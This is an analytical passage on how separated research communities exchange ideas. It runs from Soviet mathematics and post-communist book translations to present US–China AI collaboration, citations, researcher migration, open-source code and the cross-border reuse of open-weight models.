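Soviet mathematicians spent much longer apart from their Western colleagues. In 1936, a press campaign accused Nikolai Luzin, a prominent Moscow mathematician, of saving his main results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but from then on Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and at home. The authorities opened their letters from abroad and required them to get permission to publish in another country. Even at the end of the Soviet period, Moscow's international telephone exchange had only 16 circuits for calls to the United States.

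Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) compares what Soviet and American mathematicians worked on between 1984 and 1989. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics. Much of this difference in specialization went back to a few influential teachers. Andrei Kolmogorov attracted some of the best young Soviet mathematicians to Moscow from the 1930s on, and they built up the fields that interested him. John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard did the same for a branch of topology that never took hold in the Soviet Union.

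Isolation does not explain all of these differences. The Soviet state spent less on equipment, which held back computer science, and one American mathematician with Soviet contacts thought statistics was politically dangerous there because it involved sensitive data. Countries in regular contact also specialise. Quantum theory was the third most popular field on both sides, so they did not differ in everything.

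A lot of Soviet work was available in English, because American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949. Americans often didn't read the translations. In January 1962, NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and an English translation of the Soviet report had come out in 1960.

After 1990, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even Soviet papers from before the collapse received a share about 40 per cent higher than their earlier trend predicted, once Americans could meet the people who wrote them. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet researchers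 had done a lot of work on such problems. Diaconis expected to solve it with him.

If this experience had been typical, the end of the separation should have set off a burst of discoveries. Borjas and Doran estimate that 1,051 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 6.7 for American mathematicians. Borjas and Doran grouped American mathematicians by how closely their fields matched those of the Soviets, then used each group's publication record before 1992 to predict how much it would publish afterwards.

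| Group | Predicted papers a year, 1992–99 | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most Soviet-like fields (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least Soviet-like fields (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The Americans who were best placed to use Soviet ideas published about a fifth less than predicted. The émigrés' papers filled most of the gap, and the remaining difference in total output is small enough to be due to chance. Borjas and Doran also estimate that the influx reduced output by around a third for an American whose fields matched the Soviet ones perfectly, compared with one whose fields were unrelated to them. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the closest match had a correlation of only 0.63.

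Competition probably caused the losses. Many people can use a theorem at once, as Kremer's argument about population requires, but only one person can hold a particular job. American doctoral departments had 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help bring in Soviet mathematicians, and all refused. With so few new posts, the number of papers could hardly have risen much, so Americans may have learned something even though the total stayed flat. The flat total does show that access to more ideas need not lead to more output when jobs, journal pages and readers' attention stay scarce.

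Data from countries that received few Soviet émigrés might separate the effect of Soviet ideas from the effect of competition for jobs, but the results conflict. In China, which received no émigrés, mathematicians in Soviet-like fields seem to have become slightly more productive, though this may be chance. In India, which received eight, the productivity of mathematicians in those fields fell nearly as much as in the United States.

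These results are compatible with those for the First World War. American biochemists lost access to German ideas in 1914, whereas American mathematicians gained both Soviet ideas and Soviet rivals when their separation ended. Borjas and Doran measured the effects of ending the separation, not the effects of the separation itself. Nobody knows which theorems mathematicians would have proved if Moscow and Princeton had been in regular contact since the 1920s.

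### Books across the Iron Curtain

Abramitzky and Sin (2014), in *Book Translations as Idea Flows*, studied a much wider range of subjects than mathematics, using data on 800,000 translations. They compared how translation changed in communist countries after their regimes collapsed with how it changed elsewhere.

After communism collapsed, translations from Western languages into those of formerly communist countries increased by a factor of four and quickly converged to Western levels. Translations between those countries' languages fell by two-thirds, which suggests that official support had kept some of that exchange going. The size of the increase is less certain, because earlier drafts of *Book Translations as Idea Flows* put it at a factor of seven (Abramitzky and Sin 2010) and then five. All three versions report an increase and the same two-thirds fall.

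The applied and social sciences converged more than other subjects. According to the 2010 draft, the sciences caught up completely, while history caught up only partly. The Soviet satellite countries also caught up more than the Soviet countries did, according to the later draft.

The end of censorship probably explains part of the increase in the social sciences, since communist parties had their own doctrines about economics and politics. But the collapse of communism also changed what people needed to know. Few managers in a planned economy would have bought a Western book on marketing, and many of their successors had to learn the subject quickly. Some of the increase must therefore come from new demand, rather than from access to ideas that readers had long wanted. Similarly, history may have lagged because readers were less interested in other countries' past.

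Translations are also an imperfect measure of what people knew. Someone who read German or English didn't need one, and smuggled copies would not appear in the data. A translation can also sit in a library for years without effect, as happened with the Soviet journals.

### Who opened, and why

The separations differed most in how long they lasted and how they ended.

| | War and boycott | Soviet mathematics | Books in communist countries |
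|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | 12 years | About 70 years, with varying strictness | From the communist takeovers to about 1990 |
| What got through | Journals, months late | Translated journals, few letters and visits | Some translated books |
| Did knowledge diverge? | Yes, in topics, for about 15 years | Yes, in which fields were strong | Not measured |
| What ended it | The Allies relented | The Soviet state collapsed | Communist rule collapsed |

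The two sides' mathematics remained compatible after seventy years of separation. A proof that is valid in Moscow is valid at Harvard, so each side could use the other's results as soon as they talked. Separation preserved differences in their experience, including experience with the kind of problem that had defeated Diaconis. But until they talked, each side lacked much of what the other knew. This fits the remedy game, in which separation helped only after the visits began. Rivals might find it harder to combine their knowledge if it consists of doctrines, or of technologies built to different standards.

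Heylighen claims that the slower of two blocs must open up, and gives the Cold War as his example. The evidence gives this claim limited support, and the Allied boycott of German science after the First World War doesn't fit it at all. German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so the Allies were shutting out the leader. The Allies also ended the boycott, and when their council invited Germany to join in 1926, the German academies declined.

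The Soviet collapse fits better, because the economy had fallen behind. But mathematics had not, at least in the fields where Soviet schools were strong, and the government kept its mathematicians isolated for decades without having to give in. Borjas and Doran's method depends on the collapse having been a surprise. If American mathematicians had seen it coming, some would have changed fields in advance and spoiled the comparison. They cite evidence that, almost until it fell, specialists on both sides expected the Soviet system to last. The slower bloc may have been under pressure all that time, but that pressure did little to help predict when the bloc would open.

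None of the reopenings put the two sides under common control either. German mathematicians were not invited to two International Congresses of Mathematicians, but they returned in 1928 with 106 delegates at the Bologna congress. David Hilbert, who gave the opening address, said, "For mathematics, the whole cultural world is a single country." By 1940, Germany and Italy were at war with France and Britain.

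### Only the separations that ended

All three separations ended, but that is little evidence of how long separations usually last, because these studies required separations that had ended. Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians before and after the Soviets arrived, and Abramitzky and Sin needed translations from after the collapse. Cases selected this way can't show whether closed blocs tend to open. They are also not three independent cases, because the fall of communism ended two of the separations.

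The same selection may distort estimates of how much harm separation does. Governments are more likely to end a separation that harms them a lot, so the separations that ended may have been more harmful than average. A bloc that found a way to stay closed without much harm could last much longer and never appear in a study of this kind.

Closed communities are also harder to observe. Borjas and Doran found only 16 per cent of Soviet papers from the late 1980s in the main citation database, compared with 59 per cent of American ones, partly because of the spelling of Russian names. Work that a government keeps secret would not appear there.

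A fair test of Heylighen's claim would list every bloc that closed itself off and record how far behind it fell and whether it has opened yet. The list would include North Korea, whose isolation has already lasted longer than the Soviet Union's isolation of its mathematicians after the Luzin affair.

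## Papers, researchers and code that cross borders

American and Chinese AI researchers today face far weaker barriers than those around Soviet mathematics. They can work on the same online document, and most of what they publish is free for anyone to read. If their research communities are separating anyway, it should show in who writes papers together, whom they cite, where they move and whose code they use. The evidence for separation is fairly good for joint papers and much weaker for the rest.

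### Joint papers at one conference

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest annual meetings in AI research. In 2025 it drew roughly 25,000 people and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submitted papers, according to KrASIA. In January 2026 the journalist Will Knight reported in WIRED that 141 of the accepted papers, or 2.7 per cent, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. The figure for 2024 was 134 out of 4,497, or 3.0 per cent.

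Knight used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to help him go through the papers. The count is by institution, so a paper by a student from Wuhan and her supervisor, both at Stanford, counts as purely American. Companies are harder to place, because Microsoft has a research lab in Beijing and some Chinese firms have labs in California.

The number of joint papers rose by 5 per cent while the conference grew by 18 per cent, so their share fell. But the numbers are small, and a fall of this size would happen by chance about a third of the time even if nothing had changed.

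It is also hard to say whether 2.7 per cent is a lot. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 45 per cent of authors worked in China and 35 per cent in the United States, and that each paper had five authors picked at random. About 83 per cent of papers would have authors from both countries. But researchers write mostly with people in their own building, so a comparison with random co-authorship would make even Boston and San Francisco look like rival blocs.

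A fairer baseline takes the amount of foreign collaboration as given and asks how much of it goes to each partner. For NeurIPS, that would mean counting the papers Americans wrote with researchers in every other country. *Discovery* (2026), from NCSES, the statistics office of the US National Science Foundation, gives the figures for science and engineering as a whole. In 2024, 23 per cent of American papers with a foreign co-author had a Chinese one, and 15 per cent had a British one. China produced about 35 per cent of all papers from outside the United States, and Britain about 3 per cent. Americans therefore wrote with Chinese colleagues about two-thirds as often as expected from China's share of those papers, and with British colleagues more than four times as often as expected from Britain's.

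However, Chinese researchers collaborate little with anyone abroad. Only 16 per cent of China's papers had a foreign co-author, compared with 41 per cent of America's and 69 per cent of Britain's. Allowing for this removes the shortfall that made China and America look estranged. The NCSES totals imply that Chinese authors appear on roughly 22 to 25 per cent of international papers without an American author, about the same as the 23 per cent for those with one.

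Knight also counted 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions that used the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. In another count, 106 used Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. The true number of papers using the transformer must be higher, because Llama is itself a transformer and a paper that uses a language model may not mention the model's design.

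Researchers can use a published method without asking permission or contacting anyone. A student in Hangzhou, for example, can learn how a transformer works from the original paper. Co-authors have to agree to work together, often for months, and they tell each other things they don't publish, such as what they tried that failed. Diaconis, the Harvard mathematician, learned from talking with a Soviet visitor what he had not found in decades of translated journals. If Chinese researchers use many American methods but write few papers with Americans, the two countries may still share published ideas but lose access to each other's unpublished know-how.

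Use of foreign work can also reflect exchange that ended long ago. If all exchange had stopped in 2018, Chinese researchers would probably still have been using the transformer in 2025. Their use of Llama is better evidence of recent exchange, because Meta first released it in 2023.

### Joint papers since 2010

Over a longer period, joint work grew and then slowed. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, counted 9,660 joint US–China AI papers in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. Researchers in the US and UK, the next most prolific pair, wrote 3,560 together. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports more than 46,000 US–China papers over a decade.

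But the number grew by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021, the smallest rise since 2010, according to Stanford figures cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). That study also found that the share of machine-learning papers with co-authors in different countries fell between 2020 and 2024, and attributed the fall partly to less collaboration between China and the United States.

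Researchers disagree about whether joint US–China work is growing more slowly or shrinking. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, says in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that the two countries' partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports a drop of about 20 per cent in joint papers across all fields, with the biggest losses in sensitive areas of engineering. But the Emerging Technology Observatory found that joint AI papers were still increasing, by 3 per cent, although the field was growing faster. These counts use different databases and definitions of AI, so the year of the peak is uncertain, but joint work seems to have stopped keeping pace with the field around 2020.

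Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared the links between countries with a random baseline, using nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each year, they modelled random networks in which every country kept, on average, its actual number of partner countries and its actual total of joint papers. They then gave each pair of countries a score:

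z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much a pair's number of joint papers typically varies from one random network to another. If z is above 2, the two countries work together considerably more than the model predicts. This can be hard to see from raw counts. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia wrote 52, but France accounted for about 15 per cent of Tunisia's collaborations and 5 per cent of Italy's.

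From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries. China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Vietnam and Pakistan. The two did not have an unusually strong tie with each other. They wrote more papers together than in 2000, but their joint papers and the citations between them fell further below what the model predicted. Gallo and colleagues conclude that AI research is forming two poles.

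Britain and Germany have moved towards the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have moved the other way. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both. This last group matters a lot for a shared stock of ideas, because a finding needs only one route to spread. If a technique from Beijing reaches Toronto, people in Boston can learn it from people there.

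The word "poles" may also suggest more hostility than the method can detect. Gallo and colleagues found that the largest producers of AI research in Europe have also been drifting apart, while growing closer to smaller neighbours. France and Germany share a currency and a parliament, so rivalry between governments can hardly be the whole explanation. Perhaps big research communities drift apart because each has enough good partners at home and attracts smaller countries around it. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released and the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

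### Who cites whom

According to a Japanese government institute, 62 per cent of the citations to China's most-cited papers come from within China, compared with 24 per cent for the United States. China produces nearly a third of the world's papers, so it would receive many domestic citations even if nobody cared where a paper came from. The high share could also mean that Chinese scientists mostly read each other.

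Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, randomly shuffled 1.8 billion citations from papers published between 1980 and 2025 to separate home preference from the effect of a country's research output. Each paper kept its number of references and citations, and the publication years still matched. They then divided the actual share of domestic citations by the share in the shuffled network, so a ratio of 1 means no home preference. China's ratio is still above 1 but has been falling for about fifteen years, while the equivalent ratios for references in American, Indian, British and German papers have stayed fairly stable.

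Deng and colleagues take this to mean that Chinese science is becoming more international. But the ratio tends to fall as a country's share of papers grows, even if its researchers' preferences stay the same. Suppose Chinese authors are always four times as likely to cite any given Chinese paper as any given foreign one. When China has 5 per cent of the world's papers, about 17 per cent of its authors' citations are domestic, a ratio of 3.5. When it has 30 per cent of the papers, about 63 per cent of the citations are domestic, but the ratio falls to 2.1.

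So some of the decline probably comes from the growth that the method was supposed to correct for. The comparison with the United States is more convincing, since both countries are very large, and it doesn't suggest that Chinese authors have an unusually strong home preference. Deng and colleagues point out that citing your own country can be reasonable in a field it leads.

Citations between China and the United States are lopsided. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 million papers from 2000 to 2022, in all fields, using a model that allowed for distance and for how much each city publishes. After these adjustments, Chinese authors had a strong tendency to cite American papers, while Americans' tendency to cite Chinese papers was close to zero. Since about 2010, other countries have tended to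 favour China over the United States as a research partner, but they still cite Chinese papers less than the model predicts.

In the earlier model of two racing blocs, a follower that copies quickly stays only slightly behind. If citations are any guide, China copies from the United States faster than the United States copies from China. Language is probably one reason, since most Chinese scientists read English and few Americans read Chinese. Copying slowly did the Americans little harm while they did most of the best work, but China's share of that work is growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. In 2021, 64 had American authors and 33 had Chinese ones, and by 2024 the numbers were 46 and 41.

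Wu and colleagues also found that distance has become a bigger obstacle to writing papers together, despite video calls and shared documents. On their scale, its effect on international collaboration rose from 0.37 in 2000 to 0.48 in 2022. Its effect on citations never went much above 0.02, so a fall in joint papers would not show that researchers have stopped reading each other's work.

Patents show a different imbalance. China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024, but American patents received 52 per cent of the patent citations to AI patents from 2010 to 2024, compared with 30 per cent for Chinese ones. American filings cite Chinese patents much more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. This is compatible with the finding in *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) that Chinese AI patents have closer citation links to American AI patents than other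 Chinese patents do. American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, so the imbalance may reflect legal duties more than what engineers read.

### A four-day ban

On 23 March 2026 the San Diego foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's conference. NeurIPS said it would not review or publish papers from organisations in a broad US government sanctions database, which the handbook linked to. The Wire China reported that this effectively excluded companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. Four days later the organisers apologised and reversed the rule. They said they had meant a narrower list, of drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

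By then the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) and the China Computer Federation had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. CAST did not relent after the apology. It said it will not count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists. A Chinese scientist who had helped organise earlier conferences said many of his peers had decided not to submit, for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" and damaging their careers. CAST also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

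The boycott after the First World War kept German scientists out of conferences for years, at a time when journals were already arriving late. A researcher who skips NeurIPS today can still put a paper online the same day. They mostly miss the meeting itself, where people hear about unfinished work and find collaborators or jobs. The boycott also gives China a reason to build its own venues, which could matter long after the dispute is over.

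Researchers had grown cautious well before 2026. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University and communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that he saw "very few, if any" US–China collaborations, and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Knight counted 141 joint papers at the same conference, which suggests there were more collaborations than Ren saw, though the count excludes invitations people turned down and projects they never started.

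Those lost projects may have been unusually good ones. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) bases the conclusion in its title on five million papers by more than 350,000 scientists. However, strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, so joint papers might have more impact even if the collaboration added nothing.

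### Researchers who move

The *AI Index Report 2026* says that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. These figures imply that a year earlier the number was still about 55 per cent of its 2017 level, so roughly half of the fall since 2017 came in the last year.

The United States still gained more AI authors and inventors than it lost in 2025, but its net gain, a 12-month rolling average, had fallen from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26. The country had about 220,000 AI authors and inventors, more than four times as many as India, which came second. The dataset identifies only people outside China, so it can't show how many Chinese researchers went home.

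Wu and colleagues have older evidence on 8,179 scientists, from all fields, who moved abroad once. China was their second most common destination, after the United States, but was not among their five most common countries of origin. Many of those who moved to China may have been Chinese scientists returning after a career abroad. The study required at least five years of work after the move, so it doesn't cover people who left Silicon Valley in 2025.

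It is more useful as evidence on the effects of moving. Compared with similar scientists who stayed put, those who moved soon wrote far fewer papers with colleagues in their old country and more with people in the new one. Who cited them hardly changed. In the Soviet case, by contrast, Americans began to cite older Soviet papers more once they could meet the people who wrote them. Perhaps today's scientists can read each other's papers well enough without meeting. When a Chinese engineer leaves California for Beijing, she takes her know-how with her. Her former colleagues can still read what she publishes, but they will probably write fewer papers with her.

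The American and Chinese governments have both made it harder for researchers to move between countries. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that his department now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, two of China's best. *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions* (May 2026) describes limits on foreign travel by leading AI specialists. It also reports that Beijing demanded the reversal of an American social media company's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The founders were considering raising about $1 billion to buy the company back.

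Informal ties are much harder to count. Pulse Augur's *US and China AI researchers maintain deep ties despite competition*, a summary of Viola Zhou's article for Rest of World, reports that research networks, collaboration and a shared cultural identity still bind the two industries. At NeurIPS in 2025, KrASIA found recruiters speaking both English and Chinese for a company with offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing. In *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026), an American open-source organiser describes meals and candid conversations, many of them off the record, with founders and engineers in three Chinese cities.

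These accounts make it plausible that people still share a lot of know-how across the border in conversation. But there are no statistics on what former classmates tell each other privately, so nobody knows whether they share more or less than they did five years ago.

### How code crosses a border

A paper describes a method, but someone still has to turn it into working code. Open-source code saves others that work, because its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

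Suppose an engineer in Shenzhen finds a fault in PyTorch, a free toolkit, begun at Meta, that AI researchers everywhere use to build models. She copies the project, fixes the fault and sends the change to the maintainers as a "pull request". One of them, perhaps in California, checks it, asks her to tidy it up and merges it into the main version. The next time a laboratory in Berlin updates PyTorch, it gets her fix, probably without anyone there knowing who wrote it. Much of this downloading is automatic, since one program may download dozens of others that it needs to run.

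A project like this has some common control, unlike a set of papers that cite each other, because its maintainers decide what goes into the version that everybody downloads. But they can't tell a laboratory what to use the code for, and anyone who dislikes their decisions can "fork" the project, which means copying it and developing the copy separately.

GitHub is the largest host of such projects, and its Innovation Graph publishes quarterly figures on how often developers in one economy send code to projects in another. These figures are better evidence of collaboration than download counts, because each contribution goes into a project that someone else maintains. But they don't measure how much know-how crosses borders, since a corrected typo counts as much as a new algorithm.

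Developers are also hard to locate. Many in China connect through virtual private networks, which make their computers appear to be in another country, so Stanford HAI now places Chinese projects by the location developers give in their profiles instead of by internet address. Among AI projects on GitHub with at least ten stars (a kind of public bookmark), the American share fell from nearly 80 per cent in 2011 to 32 per cent in 2025, when Europe had 24 per cent, China 11 per cent and India 5 per cent. The Chinese share has hardly changed since 2019. These figures count projects by location and don't measure who works on them together.

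In *The Geography of Open Source Software* (2022), Johannes Wachs and colleagues located more than half a million active GitHub contributors in early 2021. A larger share lived in Asia, Latin America and eastern Europe than in 2010. Within countries, however, contributors were concentrated in a few regions, even more so than high-tech jobs, although code is very easy to send over a distance.

### Two interruptions

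In July 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. Some developers suddenly lost access to their private projects and could no longer buy paid services, but they could still read, copy and contribute to public projects. In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had obtained a licence from the US government to restore full service in Iran.

Linux is the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and its core, the kernel, has a long list of maintainers who each look after a part. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the project's most senior developers, removed about a dozen people with apparent links to Russia from the list. He cited "compliance requirements" and gave few details. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the decision. Another senior developer later explained that the removals applied to people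 whose employers were under American sanctions.

Russians could still download, change and run the Linux kernel, but the removed developers lost their official role in deciding which changes everyone else would get. Russia's digital ministry responded by proposing a separate Linux community with friendly countries.

Neither interruption cut anyone off from public code, but in both, American law determined who could take part in something that people worldwide relied on. A Chinese developer could reasonably wonder what would happen if the sanctions applied to her.

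China's main precaution is Gitee, a hosting service run by the company OSChina. In 2020 the Chinese government chose it as the basis for a national alternative to GitHub. Gitee can replace GitHub's storage fairly easily because developers usually manage code with a program called Git, which normally copies a project's complete history along with its code. Gitee already has copies of many popular foreign projects, so Chinese companies could keep working from those if GitHub shut them out.

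China can't replace the people who maintain the code as easily as it can copy the code. A copy of PyTorch on Gitee is up to date only until somebody in another country fixes the next fault. After a complete break, Chinese engineers would have to find and fix such faults themselves, without bug reports from users elsewhere. China has enough good programmers to do this for the most important projects, but each side would repeat much of the other's work. Rival chip software would be a separate problem.

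Gitee also carries political risk. In May 2022 it hid public projects pending review, and foreign developers who moved there would be subject to Chinese rules instead of American ones. Stanford HAI's figures exclude Gitee and GitCode, a similar service, so the flat Chinese share on GitHub might mean that Chinese open-source work has stopped gaining ground, or that more of it now happens on Chinese sites.

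### Flows and vetoes

The table shows what each measure can indicate about shared ideas, and whether that measure would differ if one decision process controlled both countries' research.

| Measure | What it says about a shared stock of ideas | Would common control change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of methods | The ideas arrived, though perhaps years ago | No: rivals use the same methods |
| Citations | Researchers know each other's published work | Not necessarily: rivals cite each other too |
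| Joint papers | Some people also share unpublished know-how | Not necessarily: colleagues in one company may never write together |
| Moves between countries | Know-how travels with people | Perhaps: a single controller could still keep people where they are |
| Contributions to shared code | Working solutions pass in both directions | Only control of the project itself is visible |

We can learn more about control from the interruptions, because they show who can stop a flow and who can overrule that decision. American law led NeurIPS, GitHub and the Linux developers to exclude people. Chinese authorities decided which conference papers would help a scientist's career and which specialists could travel. The American government couldn't make CAST count the papers, and the Chinese government couldn't lift the American sanctions. This is good evidence of at least two controllers, and would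 still be if the number of joint papers doubled next year.

The same gap exists among people who study how to govern AI. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), argues that research cooperation on the subject intensified while cooperation between the two governments broke down. The essay advocates more such research and relies on selected examples rather than a count. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have met for twelve rounds of talks since 2019, through a trade war and two changes of American president. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed international oversight. Four months later the experts updated their joint glossary of AI terms, which gives the American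 and Chinese definitions side by side.

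## AI models that cross borders

Papers and open-source code help people build an AI system, whereas an open-weight model is already trained. Someone who downloads one can use it to translate Portuguese or find a bug in a program without knowing how its developer trained it.

A model's files are large but easy to move. Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. An engineer who moves from Beijing to San Francisco also takes her skills with her, but she can work in only one place at a time, whereas a thousand companies can run Kimi K2 at once and retrain their copies for different jobs. Moonshot can't take any of the copies back.

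Models usually cross borders without the details of how they were trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open-weight models, none of which came with the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with openly available training data fell from 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 to about 39 per cent in 2025. A company that downloads a model can use and extend its skills, but would have to work out for itself how to train the next one.

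### From Moonshot to Cursor

The American company Anysphere makes Cursor, an AI program for writing and editing code. Its flagship model, Composer 2, carries the company's own brand. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Anysphere built Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

A model makes this kind of journey in four steps. The original developer trains it and posts the weights, usually on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A second company downloads them and fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. For a coding model, engineers typically give it programming tasks and adjust the weights to favour the attempts that worked. Most of what the model learned in its first training remains. Finally, the company renames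 the model and puts it into a product, whose users may not know where the model came from.

A model can cross a border and become the base for another within two months. Moonshot published a later model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. By 23 August, Harvey, a San Francisco company that makes AI for lawyers, had used it to build its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, as Chen (2026) reported in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. Chen writes for Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper with good reason to promote Chinese models, but Harvey itself named Kimi K3 as the base.

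Moonshot has no say in what Harvey does with its copy. It influences Tenet only through the training it did before July.

### Counting downloads

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's own logs to analyse 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, counting each user at most once a day. Programs often keep fetching old models that nobody really uses, so for the national shares they counted only downloads of models less than a year old. Over the whole period, models from American developers received 27.5 per cent of these downloads and models from Chinese developers 6.3 per cent. For models created in the last year of the data, China's share was larger than America's for the first time, at 17.1 per cent compared with 15.8 per cent.

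More than half of the downloads in that last year went to models from individual users or international online groups, which the data doesn't assign to any country. Many of these groups repackage other people's models. If volunteers shrink one of Alibaba's Qwen models to fit on a laptop, the downloads are counted under the volunteers, although Alibaba, a Chinese company, trained the original. Three such groups accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads, so the Chinese share of 17.1 per cent probably understates how much people were using Chinese work. The same problem affects the American figure.

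China's share is much larger in later counts. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41 per cent of the past year's downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and assigned each to the country where its developer is headquartered. China overtook the United States in late July 2025, and by March 2026 its models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

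Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting existing ones. Derivatives are better evidence of reuse than downloads, because making one takes some work. In January 2024, 58 per cent of new derivatives were based on European models, mostly those of the French company Mistral. Meta's Llama models then took the lead, and later Qwen did. By February 2026, China's share was 70 per cent and Europe's was 4 per cent. The lead had changed twice in about two years, so China's may not last either.

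The newest figures come from a report that Hugging Face published in August 2026. Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads on the site in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. Hugging Face also counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen (Fortune, 2026). Nobody seems to have explained the difference, though people don't have to tell Hugging Face when they adapt a model.

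Download counts can also greatly overstate or understate use. Programmers who test vLLM, a popular tool for running models, automatically download a small model called OPT-125M every time, and hardly any of them use it for anything else. Small models inflate the totals in general. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than ten billion weights, and Qwen has many of these. When they compared large models with others of similar size, America's GPT-OSS 120B, from OpenAI, and Nemotron 3 Super, from Nvidia, were exceptionally popular, while China's DeepSeek V3.2 did worse than its target. Counts can also be too low, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

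All these figures sort models by the developer's location, not the user's, which is their biggest gap as evidence about a global brain. A student in Shanghai who downloads Qwen counts the same as one in Chicago. The figures show that developers increasingly build on Chinese models, but not how many of the copies left China.

Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, are closer to actual use. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. But Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter data because its customers are not typical and tend to use it for models that are hard to get elsewhere. Companies that have had to disclose which models they run tell us more about what crosses the border.

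### The House report

In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives began asking American companies about their use of Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November. They said companies were turning to these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article in The Record.

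Besides Anysphere, the chairmen discussed Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so their use of these models would not appear in trade statistics.

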